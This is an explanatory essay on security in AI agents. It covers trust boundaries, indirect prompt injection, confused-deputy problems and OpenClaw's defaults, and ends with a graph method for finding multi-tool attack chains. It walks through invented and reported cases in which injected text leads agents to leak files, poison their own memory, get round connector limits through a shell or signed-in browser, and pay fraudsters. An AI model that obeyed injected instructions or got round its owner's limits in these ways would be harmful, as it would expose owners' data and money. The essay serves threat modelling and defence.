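# Trust boundaries and attack chains in AI agents with access to messages, files, services and a computer

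## Agents, trust boundaries and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions, so its output can send a message, change a file or pay a bill as well as answer a question. The agent's owner is the person who configures it and for whom it works. An agent usually acts through its owner's accounts, so outside services record its actions as the owner's. The security problem arises because an agent also reads a lot of text that its owner did not write.

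Suppose the owner of a small letting agency has connected an agent to a mailbox and a folder of working files, and asks it to summarise the morning's new mail. One message is a stranger's enquiry about a flat. It also contains text that the mail program does not display, asking any AI assistant that processes the message for the tenants' bank details. The agent finds the file with those details in the folder, attaches it to a reply and sends it. It then gives the owner an accurate summary of the mail. The owner had allowed the agent to take each of these steps, and the attack involved no guessed password or crashed program.

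Attackers have begun to write such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who receive them. This is evidence of attempts, but gives little indication of how many succeed. A loss similar to the letting agency's was possible in at least one commercial product. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious message, hidden instructions made it look up private data and put the data in a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

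### The agent loop

The stranger's email became an action through the normal working of the agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this goes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the general pattern is common to agents of all sorts:

1. The agent software assembles a context, the text that the model will process. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and the owner's request.
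2. The model generates output from that context.
3. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as fetch mail or run a command.
4. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out and appends the result to the context.
5. The software queries the model again with the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

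The first tool call in the letting agency fetches the mail. The problem starts at step 4, when the result puts the stranger's words in the same context as the owner's request. In Codex, the text can stay there for some time because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the history carries over when the owner makes another request. An email that had no effect on the morning's summary could still influence what the agent does in the afternoon, at least until the software condenses the conversation to save space.

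Codex gives each item in its initial prompt one of four roles (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. The role is only guidance to the model, and nothing in the loop itself stops the model from giving a stranger's sentence as much weight as the owner's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token (a small piece of text).

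*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports experiments with probes, which detect from a model's internal state which role it attributes a passage to. Role tags and writing style normally go together, since text tagged as the user's tends to look like questions. To separate the two, the researchers built their probes from ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags. They found that models do represent who is speaking, but that style dominates when it conflicts with the tag. An attacker can therefore write injected text in the style of a more privileged role, and the model will internally give it that role's privileges. Position in the text and plain declarations about who is speaking can have a similar effect.

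### Trust boundaries

Security engineers used threat modelling to look for such weak points long before agents existed. Designers draw a system, usually as a data-flow diagram with arrows showing what data moves between which components, and ask how someone might abuse it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, and notes that diagrams often show it as a dashed red line. Wherever an arrow crosses that line, the designer has to ask whether the receiving side should authenticate the caller, validate the data or block the flow. Microsoft's training page *Trust boundary* also gives connections to third-party services as an example.

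A trust boundary is any point where content, authority or stored state passes between parties or components that the owner trusts differently, whether or not there is a check at that point. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* reports a remark by the security researcher Crispin Cowan that Microsoft reserves the phrase "security boundary" for a trust boundary it has defended robustly over a long period. For agents, the wider term, "trust boundary", is more useful.

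Drawn this way, the letting agency's morning has five flows.

| What moves | From | To | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request for a summary | Owner | Context | The owner's login |
| The enquiry | Stranger | Mailbox | A spam filter, perhaps |
| The text of the enquiry | Mailbox | Context | Nothing |
| The bank details | Folder | Context | The agent's permission to read the folder |
| The reply and its attachment | Agent | Stranger | The mailbox credential, which is valid |

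The third row is the obvious weakness, and the damage occurs at the last. *SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), treats both as critical boundaries. Content from untrusted sources crosses the first into the model's context, where designers should regard it as hostile. The model's output crosses the second into tools that act on the world. There, the survey recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything executes it. The letting agency's agent had no such check, so an action needed only a valid credential to go through.

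### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two of the principles this setup violates are among the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

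Least privilege would have protected the bank details. Summarising mail requires only permission to read mail, but this agent could also read files and send messages because the owner wanted those abilities on other days. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job isn't known in advance. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's purpose is whatever the owner has just typed. In their example, an agent told to comment on one issue on the code-hosting site GitLab needs write access to one comment box. If the owner then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context may now contain text from outsiders and is a poor basis for choosing them. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

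Complete mediation fails less obviously, since the folder and the mailbox did check the agent's access. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the principle depends on a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. In the letting agency, each request came from the agent with the owner's authority, so the checks could not identify the stranger as the source. Protection can also cover some tools and not others. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex puts around its own shell tool, which runs commands, does not extend to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

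The standard name for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf is a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

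According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its place in the system, and it could not specify which it was using at a given moment. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own token and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user with no right to the billing file would therefore have no token for that file to give the compiler.

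An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It gets its access to the mailbox and folder from the owner, but a stranger's text may determine which file it opens and where it sends the contents. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's two jobs were separate operations in its code, so a programmer could attach the proper token to each. An agent's tool calls all come from one model processing one context, and nothing in a call records whose words prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. One line of research tries to supply this record from outside the model with information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that the labels forbid.

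### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. It refers to an attack that is possible when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted text in a single prompt and rely on the model to keep the two separate. In direct prompt injection, the attackers write to the model themselves, for instance by typing a chatbot message that overrides the developer's rules.

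In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an application will later read while doing a task for someone else. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. In Bing's browser sidebar, text on a web page could affect the model even when the user couldn't see it. An attacker could plant text where a search would find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves.

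They also foresaw the letting agency's problem, describing a possible attack on personal assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages accordingly. They added that a mail client that can read and send email could spread the injected instructions to other users, as a computer worm does. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack worked on real systems but did not measure how often.

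The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters because the person who writes the text may not be the person whose authority the agent uses. Someone who manipulates their own assistant often gains little beyond what their account already allows, whereas someone who sends a poisoned email needs no account to try to use the recipient's authority. Direct injection can be just as serious when an agent accepts messages from the public, because a stranger in a group chat can also try to use the owner's authority.

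### Why a patch does not remove it

Sources disagree about whether prompt injection is a new kind of flaw. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, groups it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and describes it as an old class of bug on a new surface. David C considers the comparison dangerous. The two sources largely agree that the cause is untrusted input reaching software that acts on it, but David C disagrees about the cure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the input separately from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction, whatever it contains. No one has an equivalent for the text inside a model's context.

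Developers instead have methods that lower the odds of a successful attack, such as training models to favour the owner's instructions or marking outside content as data. Filters that block known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a guard that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to search for. David C's forecast that there may never be a complete fix is a judgement based on how current models work, and it could turn out wrong under a different design. It is still a sensible assumption for anyone connecting an agent to a mailbox today.

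Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which an agent reads to change what it does. They compare this with programs that load new code while running. Web browsers do this constantly, and limit the risk by tracking where each script came from and restricting what it can access. Agents mostly lack a reliable record of where an instruction came from, and their means of restricting its effects are often absent or only probabilistic. A rule to ignore all instructions in retrieved text would block an attack in a stranger's email, but it would also prevent much of the work that people want agents to do.

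Patches are still useful. A vendor can close the route by which data escaped, or withdraw a permission that a tool should never have had. The next attacker has to find another route, which may be difficult, but the model remains as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

### Kinds of access and kinds of evidence

How much harm an injection can do depends on which of four kinds of access the agent has. Messaging means reading and sending messages in channels where other people, sometimes strangers, can write to the agent. Workspace files are the documents, notes and settings that the agent reads and edits, some of which shape its behaviour in later sessions. Connected services are outside accounts, such as mail or payments, that the agent uses through a connector, a software link with a stored credential. Computer use means operating a machine through its screen, browser, mouse and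 keyboard, or through shell commands. The letting agency's agent had a connected mailbox and a folder of workspace files, and the attack needed both.

The evidence about such attacks is uneven. Threat models like Dehghantanha's map the routes that a system's design leaves open and are good for finding overlooked boundaries, but they don't measure how likely a given model is to follow a hostile instruction. To estimate that, researchers run agents against prepared attacks in controlled tests and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal. This rate applies only to the models, tools and attacks tested. It may be far too low for an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording, and it may be out of date once a new model appears.

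Exercises in which people try to mislead running agents that have working accounts can catch failures that a simulated office misses. These exercises tend to involve few agents, so a successful attack proves that a failure can happen but gives only a rough idea of how often. Disclosed flaws in commercial products are better evidence that real owners were exposed, and reports of actual attacks show that somebody thought the method worth using. Both depend on what investigators looked for and what companies chose to publish, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Trials of defences measure how far a safeguard reduces successful attacks and how much useful work it prevents. Their results are most informative when the testers knew how the safeguard worked and tried to get around it.

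## What each kind of access lets in, holds and lets out

The letting agency's agent had only a mailbox and a folder. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can combine all four kinds of access, and its developers document in detail who can reach what. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, uses OpenClaw as its main example of a class of agents that also includes Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

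OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously. The gateway holds the connections to every messaging service the owner uses, such as WhatsApp, Slack or Signal, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. It passes messages to an agent runtime, which runs the agent loop. Owners can pair phones and other computers with the gateway, and a paired device can offer the agent its camera, screen recordings and location. Owners can also install skills, add-ons that outside developers publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) treats the gateway as a key trust boundary because its rules on channels, routing and sessions affect how outside influence enters the system and spreads.

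Six questions help find the boundaries in a system like this. The answers below apply to most agents with that kind of access, though an owner's settings can narrow them.

| | Messaging | Workspace files | Connected services | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write into it? | Approved senders, and anyone they quote or forward | The owner, the agent, and the author of any saved document | Anyone who can send mail, an invitation or a ticket | The author of any page or program the agent opens |
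| What can the agent read? | Messages, threads and attachments | Documents, notes and sometimes stored passwords | Whatever the credential covers | Whatever is on the screen or the disk |
| Whose authority does it use? | That of the connected chat account | That of the system user who runs the agent | The owner's | The owner's logins and the system user's permissions |
| What can it change? | What other people read and believe | Documents and the agent's own instructions | Mail, calendars, records and payments | Most things a person at the machine could change |
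| How can data leave? | In a message to any chat | Through a synced folder, or as an attachment | In mail, comments and sharing links | Through forms, uploads, web addresses and commands |
| What survives the session? | Chat history | Memory, instructions and add-ons | Sent mail, sharing settings and running jobs | Logins, downloads and scheduled tasks |

### Messaging

An outsider can often reach an agent more easily through messages than through files, services or the computer, so OpenClaw checks the sender before it processes a message. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for private messages. By default, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The owner can instead admit a fixed list of senders, admit everyone or turn private messages off. Groups have their own list, and the agent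 usually responds in a group only when someone mentions it.

The check is only as reliable as the sender identity it uses. A chat service authenticates an account, but the people in a chat see a display name, which the account's holder can often change. OpenClaw's developers classify as dangerous the settings that match senders by name on Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams and several other channels. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an exercise with running OpenClaw agents, also distinguishes displayed identity from verified authority. Channels also differ in how strongly they authenticate the identifier behind the name. OpenClaw now has a way to grade this strength, but its developers have not yet verified it for each channel.

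The sender check also covers only the person who triggers the agent. By default, the model also receives quoted text, earlier messages in the thread and forwarding details, whoever wrote them. If the letting agency's owner quotes a stranger's message and adds "can you deal with this?", the owner passes the check and the stranger's words enter the context. Owners can limit this material to approved senders, but the agent will then miss part of the conversation.

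Approval given in one place can also count in another. GitLab's advisory database lists an OpenClaw flaw in which approval for private messages on iMessage could also count as authorization in a group. In another listed flaw, OpenClaw stored a message sent from one session to another under the "user" role with no record of its origin, so it could pass as the user's own instruction.

By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages into one continuous session, whichever app they come from. This suits an owner who moves between a phone and a laptop, but with two approved senders, each writes into a context that contains the other's conversation. A setting gives every sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends this setting when it detects several people. A long session also gives an attacker time to manipulate the agent gradually. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat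 model MAESTRO framework analysis* rates such manipulation over many messages as a high risk, because each message can look harmless and a filter that would catch a direct attempt may miss it.

The default for outgoing messages is looser. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can send messages across conversations and messaging providers unless the owner restricts it. Information from a private WhatsApp chat could therefore end up in a Discord group.

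### The single-owner assumption

These defaults make sense if one person owns the agent and is the only one who gives it work. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guidance assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model". A later version, *Security trust model*, widened this to one person or a team whose members trust each other, but kept the rule of one trust boundary per gateway. Owners can easily overlook that, as a result, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them.

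Suppose the letting agency's owner adds the agent to a group chat with two plumbers so that they can arrange repairs. The plumbers don't have the password to the agency's mailbox, but either of them can now ask the agent to look something up in it. If it does, the mail service will receive a valid request from the owner's connector. Unless the owner has restricted the agent's tools, only the model's judgement can prevent a plumber from getting at the tenants' correspondence.

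Giving each plumber a separate session would help with privacy but wouldn't solve this problem, since all the sessions use the same tools. OpenClaw's developers stress that a session's identifier routes messages and doesn't authorize anyone. The privacy would also be incomplete because, by default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to the machine) can search and read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. For people who don't trust each other, the developers recommend separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

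Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, accept that the single-owner design may be reasonable for a personal assistant, but they are concerned that in practice agents end up in group channels, work for several users and see messages that nobody addressed to them. OpenClaw's developers regard a private room of family, friends or colleagues as a normal place for an agent that any member can trigger. That is defensible while the membership stays the same and nobody's account is stolen. But the software can't detect whether the people in a room trust each other, so the owner has to make sure they still do each time someone joins.

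### Workspace files and memory

Outsiders seldom write to the workspace directly. Their text arrives when the owner or the agent saves an attachment, downloads a contract or copies a code project. After that, it looks much like any other file in the folder. The file system normally lists the account that saved the file as its owner, so the agent often can't tell who wrote the text.

Some workspace files shape how the agent behaves because OpenClaw inserts them into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) whenever a new session begins. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists these files, which include the operating instructions, a description of the agent's persona and limits, a profile of the user and, if there is one, a long-term memory file. All are ordinary text files, and Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can edit every one, including its own operating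 instructions.

Under OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md*, the agent may edit its long-term memory freely in the main session and should update its instructions when it learns a lesson. The file also limits the agent, which should ask before it sends an email and should never load its long-term memory in a group chat. But these rules restrict the agent only as far as the model follows them, and the agent can also rewrite the email rule. OpenClaw's developers say explicitly that the file's notes on tools are guidance and do not control which tools exist.

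The memory rule also depends on the single-owner assumption. The instruction file describes the main session as direct chats with the agent's "human", but by default every approved private sender shares that session. If the letting agency's owner approves a bookkeeper for private messages, the bookkeeper joins a session where the agent may have loaded the owner's long-term memory and is allowed to edit it.

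Zha and Wang use the term "persistent carrier" for any stored item that can later re-enter a model's context. Besides memory files, their examples include daily notes, scheduled tasks, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs. They compare carriers by four properties:

- whether the system reads the item automatically or only on request
- who or what can write to it
- what kind of component reads it
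- what happens between the write and the next read

A stored note that a stranger has influenced becomes dangerous only when the software loads it into a context from which the agent can act. Ordinary file permissions are a poor guide to this risk because they restrict reading mainly to protect confidentiality. Hostile text can also change what an agent does after reading it.

MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker could keep control of an OpenClaw agent. Injected content leads the agent to run a script that plants instructions in its future system prompts. The attacker can then send new commands from a remote server. Deleting the message or page that started the attack would not remove the planted instructions.

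Skills also persist. OpenClaw looks for them first in the workspace, and an edit to a skill's description file can take effect on the agent's next turn. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them, but by default the agent can modify them too.

The gateway keeps its own data in a separate directory, which is the most valuable target on the machine. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in this directory may contain secrets. The directory holds WhatsApp credentials, access tokens for connected services, the lists of approved senders, and transcripts of past sessions, which can include passwords pasted into a chat. Any process with access to those files can read the transcripts.

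OpenClaw enforces one useful boundary inside the workspace. Code projects often come with a settings file that programs load when they start. OpenClaw blocks such a file from supplying the keys for the model provider, redirecting a connector's traffic or changing the gateway's settings. A project copied from the internet cannot use that file to route the owner's messages through an attacker's server. The rule applies to every settings file in that location, so it doesn't depend on detecting which ones are malicious.

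### Connected services

A connector uses the owner's credential to access a store that other people can add to. Anyone who knows the address can send mail, outsiders write invitations, customers write support tickets, and every collaborator can edit a shared document. The service checks the credential to keep strangers out of the mailbox, but that check gives the agent no reason to trust the messages strangers send.

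Chen and colleagues open their review with a scenario of this kind. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and update a project's documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials from a local file, sends them to an outside server and deletes the project's version history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate.

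The agent needed only read access to issues for this attack to start. Making a connector read-only is worthwhile because it stops the agent from damaging that service. But anyone who can write to the service can still attack the agent through it, and the harm can occur elsewhere.

Dehghantanha's survey describes the same movement between services, for example an agent that reads from a database and sends the results out by chat. Broad tokens make this worse, since they can give a misled agent access to a whole account. The survey also considers a service that an attacker has taken over, where hostile instructions come through a channel the owner has good reason to trust. Some effects continue after the conversation ends, as when an agent starts a long-running job in a cloud account and the owner keeps paying for it.

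OpenClaw can start a session automatically when new mail arrives in Gmail. Each email gets its own session, which keeps one sender's text out of the conversation about another's. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that this separation doesn't remove the agent's tools or workspace access. It suggests sending untrusted mail to a restricted reader agent, which passes a summary to the main agent. The owner must still restrict messaging between the two, because by default any agent on the gateway can message any other. The summary also carries some risk because it is based on a stranger's text.

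Outside text can enter through the connection to a service as well as through the service's content. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agent software discover and call tools on other people's servers. The server's operator writes a description of each tool, which the model uses to choose what to call. Chen and colleagues report that public registries contain tens of thousands of MCP servers, and that poisoned descriptions can induce unsafe or covert behaviour. The operator may also be able to change a description after the owner has approved the tool. Tool descriptions are usually in the context from the start, alongside the owner's instructions, whereas a hostile email has no effect until the agent fetches it.

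### Computer use

A connector offers a fixed set of operations, such as "list messages" or "create event". An agent with a browser or a shell can do most of what a person could do at the same machine, so its limits come mainly from what that machine can reach.

For a browser, the most important question is which accounts are signed in. OpenClaw normally gives the agent its own browser profile, separate from the owner's, but an owner can instead attach the agent to their everyday Chrome profile. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that the agent can then act as the owner on any site that the profile can reach. An extension lets owners share either selected tabs or all of them, and OpenClaw recommends sharing all tabs for new connections to a personal browser. Even the separate profile becomes sensitive once the owner has signed in to an account there for the agent to use.

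A screenshot of a webmail page also combines text from different sources, such as the service's buttons, the owner's folders and a stranger's message, in one image. OpenClaw can put markers around text it fetches from outside to show that it is untrusted, but a screenshot has no obvious place for them. A sender may be able to make part of the image look like a notice from the mail service, and the model would have to detect the deception from appearance alone, much as a person does with a phishing page.

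By default, OpenClaw stops the browser from opening addresses on private networks, to avoid exposing systems such as an office router or an internal database. Its developers say this is not a firewall, and some redirects, the first request from a pop-up window and certain background traffic can get past it. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending data to a public website, which the agent can do by filling in a form, uploading a file or simply opening a web address that contains the data. A tool that can only fetch pages can also send data out through the address, even if its owner thinks of it as a way to read, because every fetch sends a request to someone else's server.

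Shell access is broader still. In OpenClaw's default configuration for a trusted owner, the agent can run commands on the gateway's machine without asking for approval, which the developers describe as intentional. Their documentation is less clear about whether a sandbox contains those commands. According to the threat model, a sandbox is the default, but according to the page on prompt injection, sandboxing is opt-in and commands run on the gateway's own machine when it is off. An owner would be wise to assume it is off until they have checked. If the owner has paired a Mac, the gateway can also run commands there, subject to that Mac's approval rules.

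### How computer use gets around a connector's limits

Suppose the letting agency's owner responds to the loss of the bank details by replacing the mail connector with a read-only one. The agent can still send messages through its browser, which is signed in to the same mail account. The mail service treats these messages as if the owner had sent them, and the connector's restriction doesn't apply because they don't pass through it.

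A shell command can also bypass a restriction set in the agent software. If the owner has turned off the send tool but the stored token still permits sending, a command can read the token from the disk and use it directly to send mail. If the mail service issued a read-only token, an attacker who steals it can only read mail with it. Restrictions that a service builds into the token are therefore stronger than restrictions in the agent's settings, although an attacker who can use a signed-in browser can bypass both.

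A shell can similarly undo limits on messaging and files. OpenClaw stores its approved senders, its settings and the agent's memory in files. A command that runs outside a sandbox under the gateway's user account could edit all of them, for example to approve a new sender. OpenClaw's developers therefore treat anyone who can modify the gateway's settings as a trusted operator with control over the whole system. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the close link between logging in to the gateway and controlling what the agent executes. A leaked gateway credential can therefore lead to a much wider attack.

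An owner who wants a connector's limits to hold first has to restrict the agent's computer use. Commands need to run in a sandbox that can't reach the gateway's data directory, and the agent's browser should not be signed in to the connector's account. Sandboxing the shell isn't enough if the agent can still control a browser outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers advise against combining a sandboxed shell with control of an outside browser unless the owner trusts the agent.

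### Sixteen crossings

In the table below, the rows show the kind of access through which text enters, and the columns show the kind through which the agent then acts. The diagonal shows attacks that use only one kind of access. All the examples are invented and set at the letting agency.

| From | To messaging | To workspace files | To connected services | To computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
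| **Messaging** | A plumber in the group chat asks what a tenant wrote privately, and the agent repeats it. | A chat message gives false bank details for a landlord, and the agent saves them to its memory. | A tenant's message persuades the agent to refund a deposit that the tenant has not earned back. | A stranger sends a link, and the agent opens it in a signed-in browser. |
| **Workspace files** | Hidden text in a saved reference letter leads the agent to message the list of applicants to an outsider. | A downloaded lease template leads the agent to rewrite its own instructions. | A forged invoice in the accounts folder leads the agent to pay a fraudster. | The notes in a downloaded rent calculator lead the agent to run a harmful installer. |
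| **Connected services** | A calendar invitation leads the agent to post the owner's diary in a group chat. | A repair ticket leads the agent to add a false safety record to a tenant's file. | An email leads the agent to share a cloud folder with its sender. | A shared document leads the agent to run a command that deletes files. |
| **Computer use** | A web page leads the agent to send its address to every tenant. | A web page leads the agent to store a false rule in its memory. | A fake property listing leads the agent to cancel viewings in the connected calendar. | A page in one tab leads the agent to download bank statements from another. |

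An owner can block much of the first row by approving few senders, but that does little for the other three, where the agent meets hostile text in material that it went to fetch or that the owner wanted it to have. Crossings into workspace files may be the hardest to notice, because nothing leaves the agency and no outsider complains. A false bank account number can stay in the agent's memory until the next rent payment, when a second crossing, from files to services, turns it into a loss. Many serious attacks combine several crossings in this way.

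### What the published maps include

Other researchers and developers have divided these systems differently. OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, a draft on the project's trust site, sorts threats by the attack stages in MITRE's ATLAS. It marks five trust boundaries and lists 37 threats, rating six critical, 16 high, 12 medium and three low. Four of the critical threats involve malicious skills, and the other two are direct prompt injection and unauthorized command execution.

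The draft also lists six attack chains. One uses a skill that was malicious from the start, and another uses a compromised skill update. The other four are prompt injection that leads to command execution, data theft through fetched content, lasting access with stolen tokens, and financial fraud.

A newer copy in the project's documentation, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, has the same five boundaries and draft version number, but only 22 threats and three attack chains. It no longer has separate entries for memory poisoning and financial fraud, but this isn't evidence that either risk has disappeared. The totals in such lists depend heavily on how finely the writers divide the risks. The newer copy is also more explicit about skills, stating that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges.

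Chen and colleagues draw seven boundaries, and add a list of nine resources that an agent may affect once someone has control of it, from files and credentials to physical devices. Dehghantanha's survey works instead with the trusted computing base, an older idea in security. It consists of the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. For an agent, the survey includes:

- the model's weights and the system prompt
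- the software that runs and isolates the tools
- the storage and issuing of credentials
- the private document collections that the agent searches, together with the software that indexes them

User input, outside content and the output of tools all fall outside the base.

| Where trust changes | OpenClaw | Chen and colleagues | Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a message's sender | Boundary | Not separate from "user" | Not separate from "user input" |
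| One conversation and another | Boundary | Not listed | Not listed |
| Outside content and the model's context | Boundary | Boundary | Boundary |
| The model's output and an action | Boundary | Boundary | Boundary |
| A running tool and its host machine | Part of tool execution | Boundary | Within the trusted base |
| Memory and later sessions | A threat in the older copy | Boundary | An attack surface, outside the trusted base |
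| Add-ons and their suppliers | Boundary | Boundary | An attack surface |
| Signed-in browser sessions | Not listed | A resource at risk | Not listed |

All three maps mark the two places where the letting agency's defences failed, when the stranger's text entered the context unchecked and when the model's output became an action unchecked. They differ mostly over identity and memory. OpenClaw's developers have to decide which messages a real gateway accepts, so sender checks and sessions are prominent in their map. Chen and colleagues built theirs to classify research papers. Their boundary between user and agent concerns ambiguous requests, and it doesn't cover the plumber, who makes a clear request with someone else's authority.

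Memory is the most serious omission from OpenClaw's five boundaries, because so much of the agent's behaviour comes from files it can edit. The newer threat model's table of data flows lists messages, tool calls and web requests on their way out, but not results that come back from tools or memory that returns in a later session. Chen and colleagues compared 12 defence systems and found none that explicitly protected the integrity of stored memory. Of the 50 papers they covered, 17 dealt with the boundary between outside content and the agent, and only two with the supply chain.

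Dehghantanha's survey includes the model's weights in the trusted base and also calls the model an untrusted code generator. These claims are compatible because the owner depends on the weights not being tampered with, which would undermine everything else, but untampered weights can still produce a harmful tool call. The system prompt is a harder case. The survey includes it in the trusted base too, but OpenClaw assembles part of it from memory and instruction files that the agent edits after reading strangers' text. An outsider may therefore be able to influence OpenClaw's system prompt with a well-written email. Protecting the prompt would mean controlling who can write to those files, but the survey's list omits the files.

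OpenClaw's developers also map some threats that they don't accept as vulnerabilities. They normally take no action on reports of prompt injection that bypasses no policy, login check or sandbox, or on reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. The letting agency's loss would fall into the first group, even though they rate direct prompt injection as critical in their threat model. The policy is coherent, since no check failed and there would be no specific bug to fix. But a count of OpenClaw's acknowledged vulnerabilities would leave out many of the crossings in the table above.

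*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed users' and developers' concerns about OpenClaw's security in 162 Reddit posts, with 1,787 comments, and 180 GitHub issues. The researchers attribute the concerns to recurring failures at trust boundaries more than to isolated bugs, and find that familiar weaknesses become worse when memory, tools, third-party skills, credentials and local execution are combined in one system. People who post about security are not a random sample of owners, and a reported concern isn't always a working attack, so the study is better evidence of which boundaries worry people than of how often attackers cross them.

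## How separately safe permissions combine into an attack chain

Owners usually approve an agent's tools one at a time. They might connect a mailbox, add a folder a few weeks later, and then turn on the browser. Each approval screen describes only the new tool, not what the agent could do by combining it with the tools it already has.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give an example that involves no attacker. An agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two and emails the result to a distribution list. Each call is authorised, but the email contains salary data that the company meant to keep internal. They call this "permission laundering", because the restriction on the spreadsheet doesn't follow the data into the summary. They also cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 multi-tool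 vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real-world agent applications.

A conventional security review can miss an attack that passes through several components. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) applies STRIDE, a standard checklist of threat types, to an office assistant. Access to the mailbox requires a login, a filter screens retrieved documents, outsiders can't edit the system prompt, and the connectors are on an approved list. Every component passes, but an email can still influence what the agent retrieves, then what it plans, and finally which tool it calls to send data out. STRIDE would treat these steps of a single attack path as separate threats.

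### A graph of preconditions and effects

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, a project at Meta, describe a way to find such paths. They define each tool by three things:

- its preconditions, which are the inputs, resources and permissions it needs
- its effects, which are the information it produces or the changes it makes
- the harms that those effects could cause

A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings. It lets the recipient open the document, and the possible harm is unauthorized access.

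The tools become points in a graph. An arrow, or edge, runs from one tool to another whenever an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. A tool that creates documents has an edge to the sharing tool because creating a document gives permission to change its sharing settings. Reading a document doesn't give that permission, so it can't satisfy this precondition. Even when there is an edge, the second tool may have other preconditions that remain unmet.

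In this graph, an attack chain is a path that starts at a tool where attacker-controlled text can enter and ends at a harmful effect.

### Four tools at the letting agency

The letting agency's agent now has a mail reader, file search, document sharing and a browser.

| Tool | Preconditions | Effects | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | A mailbox login | Messages enter the context, with any links and addresses in them | None by itself |
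| File search | A search term and access to the folder | A file's contents and location enter the context | None by itself |
| Document sharing | A document's location, a recipient's address and permission to share | The recipient can open the document | An outsider sees a private document |
| Browser | A web address, and any text to send with it | The site receives the text, and the page enters the context | An outsider receives private data |

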